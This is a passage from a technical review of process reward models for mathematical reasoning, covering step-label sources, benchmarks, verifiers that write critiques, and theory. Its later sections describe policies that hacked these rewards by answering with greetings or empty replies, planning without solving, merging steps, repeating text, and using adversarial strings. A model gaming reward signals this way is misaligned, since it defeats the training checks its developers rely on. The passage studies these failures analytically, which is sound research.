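Annotators found errors in the steps of 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These solutions came from models from 2024 and earlier, but the error rates still undermine the assumption behind Monte Carlo labels. A correct answer is weak evidence of sound steps when about half the solutions that reach one contain an error, as on Omni-MATH.

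### What Monte Carlo labels measure

Alibaba's Qwen team tried to build a PRM from such labels, then investigated why the results were disappointing. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that Monte Carlo labels suit a *value model*, which predicts the chance of future success, whereas a PRM should assess whether the current step is correct. The chance of success depends partly on the model that completes the solution, which has no bearing on whether the step is correct.

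They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. The table gives each version's accuracy in choosing among eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks, and its ProcessBench F1.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
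| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Training on human labels produced the best error detection with the least data, though the labelled solutions also differed. The two Qwen rows make a cleaner comparison because the Monte Carlo count and the model judge were applied to the same solutions. Training on the Monte Carlo labels gave better results on grade-school problems but much worse results on olympiad problems, where completers often fail even from sound steps. The resulting PRM accepted 91.2% of sound GSM8K solutions but only 54.4% of sound Omni-MATH solutions, as one would expect if it had learned to treat difficulty as error. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data had the opposite fault on Omni-MATH, accepting 95.0% of the sound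 solutions but finding the first error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo count and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 remained, and a PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. After this filtering, hard labels worked better than soft ones. A soft label scores a sound step as only half right if the completer fails half the time, and eight continuations give only a rough estimate of that rate. Raising the number of correct endings required for a positive label made the results worse. The final PRMs, built with the same filter, scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

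### Why best-of-N scores can mislead

In the table above, the best-of-8 column nearly reverses the order of the last three rows, which explains how *Math-Shepherd*'s labels could look better than human ones in one experiment and much worse in another. The column also doesn't show that a plain majority vote reached 66.2%, more than any of the four PRMs.

Best-of-N gives full credit for a correct answer with faulty reasoning, so a PRM that rightly rejects such a solution can lose accuracy. Most PRMs rarely reject these solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions with correct answers and wrong steps. Averaged over the four problem sets, the two finished Qwen models found the first error 53.9% and 58.1% of the time, while the other PRMs found it between 3.8% and 38.2% of the time.

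Developers who tune a PRM for best-of-N may also end up with something close to an ORM. For four of the openly available PRMs, the lowest step score fell on the last step, which normally states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Since the lowest step score largely determines the product or minimum used to rank solutions, these PRMs were choosing largely by the final answer. Best-of-8 results also reveal little about how well a model judges steps. Qwen's own 72-billion-parameter PRM and ORM reached nearly the same best-of-8 accuracy, 69.3% and 68.9%, despite ProcessBench scores of 78.3 and 38.9.

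Song, Su and colleagues (2025) found the same disconnect with a different test, *PRMBench*. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct PRM800K solutions to introduce particular faults, producing 6,216 problems with 83,456 labelled steps in nine categories. Some faults, such as redundant steps and circular reasoning, leave every statement true. Others include contradictions between steps, missing conditions, and rules applied where they don't hold. One category contains only correct alternative solutions, to test for false alarms. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and approved over 92% of the changes.

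The score combines success on faulty and sound steps, and random guessing earns 50. People scored 83.8. The top model score was 68.8, shared by an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model and OpenAI's o1-mini, which was tested on only a small subset. Qwen's larger PRM scored 68.2. These results date from 2025. On redundant steps, the Qwen PRM scored 50.4, no better than guessing. A redundant step contains no error, so training on correctness labels does not teach a PRM to mark it down. Some PRMs approved almost every step. One passed 95.0% of sound steps but caught only 13.0% of faulty ones.

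Across seven PRMs, the rank correlation between PRMBench scores and best-of-8 accuracy was −0.05. *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM scored 47.0 on PRMBench, below chance, yet its best-of-8 accuracy was 74.3%, slightly above the 73.4% of Qwen's smaller PRM. The models are too few and their accuracies too similar to rule out a relation, but best-of-8 accuracy barely distinguished these PRMs even though they differed widely in how well they judged steps.

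### Verifiers that write a critique first

In the original ProcessBench tests, general models that wrote a critique often did better than specialised PRMs. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Qwen, scored 71.5 and o1-mini 87.9, while the best PRM, trained on PRM800K, scored 56.5. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) calls the usual PRM *discriminative* because it scores each step directly, with a fixed amount of computation. A *generative* PRM writes its reasoning about the steps before marking them, so developers can spend more computation on a difficult solution by making the PRM write more.

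That paper's verifier, ThinkPRM, writes long critiques in the style of a reasoning model. The verifier in *GenPRM* (2025) also writes and runs code to check calculations before it judges a step. GenPRM improves with more computation at test time, but each judgment takes more computation than reading off a score, and the tests were mostly on mathematics.

GenPRM and ThinkPRM also need expensive training data. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that their developers used reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters to write example critiques, then filtered the critiques against Monte Carlo or human labels. In the paper's comparison, the 32-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 77.6 on ProcessBench, about the same as Qwen's discriminative PRM, which is more than twice as large. The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored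 59.1, so writing a critique doesn't guarantee a good judgment.

### Step labels from a verdict on the whole solution

Fan and colleagues' own method, TIPS, needs no step labels in training. Given a problem and a solution, the verifier writes a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that precedes its answer, followed by a label for each step and a verdict on the final answer. The reward depends only on the verdict, and is 1 if the verdict matches the known outcome and 0 otherwise.

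Training uses GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the verifier writes four critiques of one solution and two reach the right verdict. Those two receive an advantage of 0.5 and the others −0.5, and each advantage applies to the whole critique, including its step labels. Training therefore also reinforces wrong step labels in critiques that reach the right verdict. Fan and colleagues expect training to favor accurate checking over many samples, because a verifier that finds real errors will reach the right verdict more often.

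They support this with an inequality. Let Z be the chain of thought, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and R what the verifier has already worked out before it starts writing. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the reasoning contains about the steps. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning. The second is the entropy of the verifier's error rate, which is small when its verdicts are reliable. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if all the step labels were known. This term is small in mathematics, because sound steps nearly always lead to a right answer.

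The inequality is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the verifier will find the wrong step, which the method requires. A chain of thought that contained only the correct verdict would satisfy the inequality, since knowing that an answer is wrong tells the verifier that some step is probably wrong, but not which one.

The experiments provide better evidence. Fan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on 3,200 solutions to problems from the MATH training set, labelled only by outcome, and its ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Their comparison included these models:

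| Verifier | Source of supervision | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompted only | 87.9 |
| TIPS, 4B reasoning model | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | Prompted only | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompted only | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Monte Carlo and model-judge labels | 78.3 |
| GenPRM, 32B | Monte Carlo labels and a stronger model's critiques | 77.6 |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | Human labels and a stronger model's critiques | 59.1 |
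| ImplicitPRM, 4B | 197,000 outcome labels | 41.5 |

TIPS scored higher than any other trained PRM in the comparison, but o1-mini, a model from 2024, had the highest score overall. The comparison leaves out the strongest general models of autumn 2026. ImplicitPRM, which derives step scores from outcome labels without writing a critique, used about 60 times as much data as TIPS and scored far lower.

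Writing the chain of thought appears to be essential. In an ablation with the instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter model, training raised the score by 13.9 points when the model wrote its reasoning first, but by only 0.7 when it gave only labels. Better problem-solving doesn't explain the gain, since training the same model to solve problems instead of judging them slightly lowered its ProcessBench score, from 63.8 to 62.8.

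Two annotators checked 60 of the TIPS-trained instruction model's critiques by hand. The model had located the first error correctly in 47 of them, but its explanation of the error was wrong in 9 of those 47, or about one in five. An older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's verdicts improved quickly during training, but its step judgments peaked early and then got worse, apparently because it had learned to predict the outcome without careful checking. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the critiques start to shorten.

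Most of the improvement again does not show up when the models choose among solutions. With eight candidates per problem, the untrained reasoning model averaged 72.8% and the TIPS version 73.3%, although their ProcessBench scores differ by almost 25 points.

TIPS hasn't made step annotations unnecessary in other designs. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, also from September 2026, compared several PRMs on ProcessBench. Machine-made pseudo-labels led to a very low score, while Qwen's PRM, with its large stock of step labels, did best overall.

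### Outside mathematics

Fan and colleagues also trained TIPS on 2,905 records of agents searching for information, calling software tools or serving customers, and tested whether it could find an agent's first mistake. Accuracy rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for the model that had gained 25 points in mathematics. They attribute the smaller gain to a looser link between steps and results. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action or gathering too little evidence, even if no single step in the record is wrong.

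*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* tested whether step scoring helps to choose answers across many subjects. One of the benchmarks was MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic fields. It extends beyond mathematics, but its questions have known answers, so it does not cover human preference. The table shows the accuracy of the answer chosen from 16 candidates, for solutions by two models.

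| Method of choice | Gemma 2 9B solutions | Llama 3.1 70B solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.54% | 55.01% |
| Discriminative ORM | 64.93% | 61.93% |
| Discriminative PRM, minimum | 64.88% | 61.27% |
| Generative ORM | 69.96% | 64.59% |
| Generative PRM | 64.34% | 62.22% |

Step scoring loses its advantage here. Discriminative PRMs roughly match the ORM, and among verifiers that write critiques, judging the whole solution beats judging its steps by 5.6 points on Gemma's solutions and 2.4 on Llama's. All the reward models comfortably beat the majority vote, so learned scores still work outside mathematics.

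Errors in judging steps could explain this, because they accumulate. If a PRM wrongly marks 3% of correct steps as mistakes, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongly marked step is 26% for a correct ten-step solution and 60% for a thirty-step one. Under the minimum rule, one such error can be enough to reject the solution. A PRM may also penalise a solution for a mistake that it later corrects, while an ORM can credit the recovery. Both effects should grow with the length of the reasoning and with noise in the step labels. They don't by themselves explain why the gap is so much wider for generative verifiers than for discriminative ones.

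## Whether step feedback adds information that results lack

Fan and colleagues' verifier learned to find wrong steps from labels that marked only whole solutions as right or wrong. This is surprising because the result of a long solution seems to carry little information about any one step. If a thirty-step solution ends in a wrong answer, at least one step is wrong, but over a billion combinations of right and wrong steps are possible. One would therefore expect learning from results to take vastly more data than learning from step labels. Two mathematical analyses have tested this expectation, and they appear at first to contradict each other.

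### When results are enough

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) assume that every step has a true reward that depends only on the step and the situation in which the policy takes it. Process data record the reward of each step, while outcome data record only the total. They fit step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, much as a shopper could work out prices from enough receipts that list only the items and the total. Any training method that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones.

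Their theorem bounds the resulting error. For solutions of H steps, of which n have known totals, it holds with high probability that

error ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(m/δ) / n)

The error is the gap between a policy's true average reward and the average that the fitted step rewards predict for it. C measures coverage, m is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. Solving for n shows that the data needed grow with the cube of H, so solutions twice as long need up to eight times as much data. Learning from true step rewards also takes data in proportion to C. Jia and colleagues therefore conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from polynomial factors in H.

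Coverage describes how well the existing data represent what a new policy would do. For any step in a given situation, we can compare how often the new policy takes it with how often the policy that produced the data took it. C is the largest such ratio over all steps and situations. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. If the data come from random choices, a policy that always picks the better option takes each step twice as often as the random policy did, so C is 2. But its whole path of 20 choices appears in the data only about once in a million attempts. The usual worry about outcome feedback is based on the ratio for whole paths, which here is about a million.

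Jia and colleagues avoid that ratio by proving what they call the change-of-trajectory-measure lemma. Fitted step rewards can be wrong and still add up correctly, if an excess of 0.3 early in a path cancels a shortfall of 0.3 later. A new policy might combine the beginning of one path with the ending of another, and the errors might no longer cancel. If f is the error in a path's total, the lemma limits this danger, up to logarithmic factors:

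average f² under the new policy ≤ constant × H³ × C × average f² in the data

This is because many recorded paths pass through the same situation but begin and end differently. If the combined error before that situation varied much between paths, some beginnings would meet endings that didn't cancel their errors, and the totals in the data would come out wrong. So if the totals are accurate, the combined error before a shared situation must be nearly the same on every path, as must the combined error after it, and the two cancel for the new policy too. Situations where this fails must be rare in the data, and coverage keeps them rare under the new policy. The individual step rewards can still be wrong. If every path has one step scored 0.3 too high and a later one scored 0.3 too low, the errors don't affect the choice of policy, but they would mislead anyone trying to find the faulty step.

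The result extends to people's comparisons of whole answers. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the bound depends on H, C and n in the same way but is multiplied by V × e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 for V = 1 and 1,200 for V = 3. When two answers differ greatly in reward, people nearly always choose the same one, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap.

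### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantee concerns the amount of data needed, and finding the best-fitting step rewards may still take too much computation. GRPO does not try to find them and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Jia and colleagues suggest that any benefit of step labels in experiments probably comes from limitations of the training algorithms. Developers limited to those algorithms may still benefit from step labels.

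The theorem also takes the data as given, whereas a policy in training affects what data it collects. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. Under further assumptions, their algorithm learns from outcomes with an amount of data that again grows with H³. It has to estimate the step rewards and the value of future steps together, because fitting the rewards first can keep the policy from ever gathering informative data. They also constructed a problem of only two steps in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with d, the dimension of the reward function. With step feedback, about d²/ε² attempts are enough to come within ε of the best policy.

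A more basic problem with language models is that the situation at each step is the whole text so far, so two solutions that differ in their first line never share a situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token is a step, coverage of single steps essentially reduces to coverage of whole paths. In the example with 20 choices, C would rise from 2 to about a million. The theorem remains true but guarantees little unless texts that establish the same facts can count as the same situation.

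Finally, the theorem assumes that the totals are right and are all that matters. When only the answer counts, a faulty step that leaves the answer correct does not lower the total, so the theorem does not apply to trace error. Jia and colleagues list correcting such steps as one of the advantages of process supervision.

### Rewarding progress

Outcomes can also supply a sound step reward if developers can run continuations from intermediate points. For any chosen policy μ, the advantage of a step is

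advantage = μ's chance of success after the step − μ's chance before it

Jia and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises the sum of these advantages also maximises its own chance of success, because the two quantities differ, on average, only by a constant, which is μ's chance of success at the start. The proof does not extend to a policy that maximises the sum of the chances of success themselves, which *Math-Shepherd*'s soft labels estimate.

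Suppose μ starts with a 30% chance of success. One first step leads to a safe route, which succeeds 60% of the time whatever steps follow. Another leads to a hard route, where μ succeeds 10% of the time but the right second step guarantees success.

| Route | Sum of success chances | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 |
| Hard, with the right second step | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 |

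The hard route always succeeds, but adding up the chances of success favours the safe one. Adding up the advantages instead favours the hard route. Jia and colleagues show that, in one constructed problem, adding up the chances loses at least a third of the maximum reward.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues had already built training rewards on this principle in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). They call the advantage *progress* and the policy μ a *prover*. Suppose a search can keep only one of two partial solutions. The first solution's latest step lowered its chance of success from 0.70 to 0.65, while the second's raised its chance from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by chance of success keeps the first, even though its latest step did harm. The progress scores are −0.05 and +0.20, and Setlur and colleagues add a weighted progress score to the chance of success so that both count.

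The prover must differ from the policy under training, because reinforcement learning already uses the policy's own advantages and scoring steps by them would add nothing. It must also be neither too weak nor too strong. One way to make a stronger prover is to let the policy try K times and keep the best answer, which raises its chance of success from p to 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows the progress score of a useful step that raises p from 0.10 to 0.20.

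| Prover | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

With 32 attempts, the prover succeeds almost regardless of the step, so the score barely separates useful steps from useless ones. In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments, 4 attempts worked better than 2 or 32. A weaker model could also help a stronger one. For a 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than one of the policy's own size.

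These experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models on competition mathematics with known answers. Searching with progress scores raised accuracy by more than 8% over choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. Some of this gain came from the search, since using progress scores only to choose among complete solutions gained about 4% for the 9-billion-parameter model. In reinforcement learning, progress scores raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards and made training five to six times as sample-efficient. Earlier machine-labelled process reward models had gained only 1–2%. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from small models from 2024.

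Setlur and colleagues attribute the gains to exploration. A useful step earns credit even if the solution reaches a wrong answer, so the policy keeps sampling it. This is compatible with Jia's theorem, which doesn't cover exploration. The prover's continuations also add outcome data from intermediate points, although the answer key remains the only standard of correctness.

### How quickly a step's effect fades

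In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) calculates how many results it takes to tell whether one particular step was sound. Suppose a line of reasoning is either on track or off track, and each later step has a 5% chance of switching it, as errors creep in or the model repairs them. A good step leaves the reasoning on track, and a bad one leaves it off track. Ten steps later, the chances of being on track differ by 35 percentage points between the two cases, and forty steps later by only 1.5. If the answer is right only when the reasoning ends on track, an answer reached forty steps later is almost as likely to be right after a bad step as after a good one.

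Emadi measures the difference by χ² divergence, which compares two probability distributions and determines how many samples it takes to tell them apart. Let Δ² be the divergence immediately after the step, η the largest share of it that can survive each later step, and k the number of steps left. For the two error rates, mistaking good for bad and bad for good, to sum to at most ε, the number of results n must satisfy

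n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^k × Δ²)

The bound applies when the signal is weak enough that η^k × Δ² is at most 1, and it grows exponentially with k. A set of n results cannot reliably reveal the quality of steps more than about ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η) steps from the end, a distance that Emadi calls the *critical horizon*. With a million results and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 and 32 for η = 0.7. Doubling the number of results adds only 6.6 steps when η = 0.9.

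Sampling many continuations from one point helps only to a limited extent. If their results have a correlation of ρ, W continuations are worth W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, 500 continuations are worth about 5. For a language model on grade-school problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, which caps the value at about two. This cap applies to conclusions about a type of step across many problems, because all continuations of one text share its peculiarities. Independent continuations of a fixed text can still be used to estimate that text's chance of success, which a progress score needs, but detecting a difference of 1.5 points would take thousands of them.

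Emadi proposes occasional checkpoints where a person or a checking program judges the reasoning so far. A step's effect then has to last only until the next checkpoint. If every step weakens the signal equally, evenly spaced checkpoints work best, and a 50-step process with a critical horizon of 48 needs only one. This argument supports labeling some steps, but not necessarily every step.

The decay formula matched measurements on synthetic chains, for which Emadi set η in advance. Estimating η from real data is still future work, so it is unclear how often a language model's solutions extend past the critical horizon.

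### Why both results can hold

The two analyses differ in what they assume and in what they try to learn.

| | Jia and colleagues | Emadi |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find a policy with a high average reward | Judge one particular step |
| Outcome | Sum of step rewards | Success or failure at the end |
| Coverage | Bounded | Worsens exponentially with length |
| Effect of a step on later ones | No assumption about fading | Fades at every later step |
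| Data needed | Polynomial in length | Exponential in distance from the end |

Emadi attributes the disagreement to coverage. If the coverage measure C grows exponentially with the length of the chain, so does the amount of data required in Jia's theorem. This applies to text when every new prefix counts as a new situation, but coverage can't be the whole explanation. The on-track example has only two situations, and the data would include plenty of both, so C can stay small if the data also include the available choices. Even then, results carry almost no information about a step forty places from the end.

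In that example both results hold, because a step whose effect has faded to 1.5 points hardly changes the chance of success. Misjudging the step in training lowers the policy's reward only slightly, though it may matter a great deal to a person who needs sound reasoning. The loss of reward stays small only if the later steps don't change. If the policy learned to make fewer random errors, the effect of early steps would last longer, making those steps both more important and easier to judge from results.

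### Step scores from a fallible judge

In preference training, the source of a step score matters more than the sample size. A *derived* score comes from outcomes alone. Monte Carlo labels and progress rewards are derived, as are the labels in *AutoPSV* (2024), which depend on how much each step changes the confidence of a verifier trained on final answers. An *independent* score comes from a judge who examines the step itself, as Lightman's labellers did.

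If the outcome judge is fallible, a derived score measures how much a step raises the chance of approval. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge approves 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, or 60% overall. The policy then adds a confident but empty paragraph, which leaves correctness unchanged but raises approval of wrong answers to 48%, about the same increase as Wen and colleagues measured for programs. Overall approval rises to 69%, so the paragraph gets a progress score of +0.09. Sampling more continuations would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the judge's error. Jia's theorem for preferences doesn't fix this either, because it concerns the reward behind people's choices, whether or not they chose well.

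An independent step judge could flag a useless paragraph, or a false line in an answer that is right. If the outcome judge consistently overlooks such faults, collecting more of its approvals won't reveal them. The correction works only if the step judge makes different mistakes from the outcome judge. Uesato's raters often disagreed about faulty steps behind correct answers, so even careful human marking doesn't guarantee a correction. A hurried person who is misled by a confident tone in a whole answer may also be misled by it when judging each line, and a model trained on that person's preferences would probably learn the same weakness.

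## Training a model against step scores, and how it games them

A PRM's scoring errors do limited harm when it only picks among finished answers. Suppose it overrates one odd kind of answer, which the policy generates once in 10,000 attempts. In best-of-8, that kind of answer can spoil at most about 8 choices in 10,000. In reinforcement learning, a policy that generates 512 answers per update will produce one such answer about every 20 updates. Training then makes such answers more likely, so they appear and are reinforced more often, until the policy may generate little else.

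Researchers have observed models gaming step scores mostly in mathematics with known answers, using policies of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in one household game. Because the answers are known, researchers can see the process reward model's (PRM's) score rise while accuracy falls. None of these experiments trained models on human preferences, which have no answer key that would reveal such a gap.

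### How step scores enter training

With step scores, GRPO can give each step of an answer its own advantage instead of using the same one for every token. Each step has a *return*, traditionally the sum of its score and the scores of all later steps. The later scores count because an early step partly determines what follows. The advantage for every token in a step is that step's return minus a baseline, such as the average for other answers to the same prompt.

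Training against step scores demands more of a PRM than best-of-N selection does. If the PRM scores every step 0.1 too high, the solution with the highest minimum step score stays the same. But when training sums the scores, each extra step adds another 0.1 of error, which favors longer answers. The policy also sets where steps are divided, often just by leaving a blank line, so it can change its reward through layout alone.

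DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing its reasoning model R1 and gave them up. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give three reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale.
- A policy will inevitably hack a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM takes extra resources and complicates the pipeline.

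The R1 team still considered PRMs useful for reranking answers and guiding search. Their verdict against training on PRM scores carried weight because R1 succeeded with rewards from simple rules, but they explained it only briefly and gave no measurements. Setlur and colleagues had already reported gains from training on progress scores, so such training does not always fail, and later experiments show more precisely what goes wrong when it does.

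### Why adding up the scores fails

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that the main cause of the hacking is the usual practice of adding up step scores. Their method, PURE, credits only the worst step. If a PRM scores four steps at 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4, where a negative score marks a step as wrong, the sum is 1.5, so the solution is rewarded despite the error. Under PURE it gets −0.6.

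| Step | PRM score | Return when summing | Return under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Summing the scores gives the first step a high return even though the solution goes wrong two steps later. An extra opening step that scored 0.9 would have a return of 2.4, so the policy gains by adding easy steps. Under PURE, the extra step would change nothing, because the minimum score would still be −0.6. PURE also penalizes the steps before the error for leading to it, and neither rewards nor penalizes the step after it.

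PURE obtains these returns by reweighting the scores before the usual code adds them up:

new score of step i = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

Here r_i is the PRM's score, and the temperature T sets how strongly the lowest score dominates. At T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the third step in the example receives over 99.99% of the weight. The sum is then almost exactly −0.6 for the first three steps and 0 for the last.

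Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step answer from training. The first three steps planned a solution, and the other six carried it out with mistakes. Before any baseline was applied, summing gave the planning steps advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and gave all six solution steps negative ones. A policy trained this way learns to plan without solving the problem. PURE, with T set to 1 for the illustration, made all nine advantages negative and penalized the first wrong step most.

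To test this, they trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 policies on about 8,000 competition problems. Summing the step scores made training collapse at update 25. By update 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. Checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With PURE, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

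| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | AMC 2023 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Answer check on every problem | 48.3% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| PRM only | 48.3% | 60.0% | 45.4% |
| PRM, plus answer check on 10% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 46.0% |

The paper reports an average of 49.3% for the PRM alone, but the five scores in that row average 48.3%. Training with the PRM alone therefore matched training with the answer check, and it took only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. The combined reward's five-point lead comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition questions, where the model trained with it answered nine more correctly. On the other four benchmarks, it led by less than a point.

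The other two policies give better support for combining the rewards. They beat the full answer check by 3.8 and 2.7 points, with the gains spread over several benchmarks. All these scores come from the best checkpoint saved during training, which makes any method that later collapses look better than it is. Adding a few checked answers probably helps, though by less than you would expect from the 53.3% figure.

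### Fewer steps, fewer mistakes

Crediting only the worst step removes the reward for extra steps, but it creates a milder incentive to leave steps out, because adding a step can never raise the minimum score and may lower it. With the PRM as the only reward, hacking returned at about update 270, when the PRM's scores rose while correct answers became much rarer.

Cheng and colleagues report three kinds of hacking, including the following two. When training summed the step scores, the policy planned without solving. Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven steps about which identities might help and never calculated anything. In another version of training, the baseline penalised answers with more steps, so the policy stopped leaving blank lines between steps and wrote its whole solution as one step, which left the PRM only that step to score. Computing the baseline over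 tokens instead of steps fixed this.

The most common kind of gaming with PURE was an answer with no real steps, such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty reply. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point. A greeting contains no error, and a solution might still follow it. Cheng and colleagues consider this failure inevitable for such PRMs when they are the only source of reward.

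The final-answer checker can also fail. In a run that combined both rewards but doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, the checker began to accept some long, highly repetitive answers at update 361, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from answers that a program identified as repetitive helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in slightly different words.

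### High scores and almost no correct answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme result in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on the 2024 AIME, an invitational exam for strong American high-school students, using GRPO with a PRM's score as the only reward. In one run, the reward was the last step's score from a small PRM by Skywork, another developer of open models. In the other, it was the lowest step score from Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM.

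The Skywork reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The Qwen reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates, and accuracy fell to zero. The paper combines these two runs when it summarizes the result as a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

With the Qwen PRM, the policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is perfect. Scoring a response by its lowest step led to greetings under PURE for the same reason. The PRM's scores also depended little on whether a solution fitted the question. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the question and kept the solution, the solution's score fell by only 0.07 on average.

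With the Skywork PRM, the policy wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had the trained policy answer problems from the 2025 exam, then reworded its answers without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

- before training: 0.246
- after training: 0.641
- after training and rewording: 0.472

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. This drop probably reflects wording that the policy had learned to use, because reworded solutions from outside this training run lost only 0.02 on average when scored by a larger Skywork PRM. The remaining 57% means that the PRM also overrated something in the content that rewording left unchanged. It is not evidence of better mathematics, since hardly any answers were correct.

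The policy in the AIME experiment could solve almost none of its training problems, so it could hardly raise its reward by reasoning better. The results are therefore weak evidence about policies that can already solve some of theirs. PURE's policies started at 61–72% on MATH-500 and improved before they began to hack the reward. The AIME experiment is good evidence that a PRM's score can become meaningless, but not that training against a PRM never helps.

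Tiwari and colleagues also used a gradient search to find 100-token strings that raise the scores of wrong solutions. On new problems, such a string raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. It raised the larger Skywork PRM's average by only 0.06 and slightly lowered the Qwen PRM's. Yet a model trained in the ordinary way on the Qwen PRM's scores learned to game them within 100 updates, so resistance to inserted nonsense is a poor guide to how well a PRM will hold up as a reward.

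When the researchers changed the numbers in a question but kept the old solution, the Qwen PRM's score dropped by 0.85 on average, so it does check some of the mathematics. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that current PRMs detect fluent text instead of verifying reasoning. Its evidence on mismatched questions is also inconsistent. According to the main text, the Skywork PRM penalises a solution paired with the wrong question and the Qwen PRM largely fails to, but in the appendix table Qwen's average drop is 0.32 and Skywork's is only 0.20.

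### A PRM without labels that was harder to hack

PRMs trained on the same solutions can fail in different ways. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM without human labels or answer keys. A general 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reads a solution with a plus sign after each step up to some point and a minus sign after the next step. The probabilities it gives to those signs measure how plausible it is that the step marked minus is the first error. The PRM learns to pick the first-error positions that are most plausible by this measure when several solutions are scored together.

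For comparison, they trained the same model on PRM800K's human labels. They then used each PRM as the only reward in PURE's set-up, with three runs per combination.

| Policy | PRM with human labels | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Hacked within 50 updates | No hacking in 532 updates |
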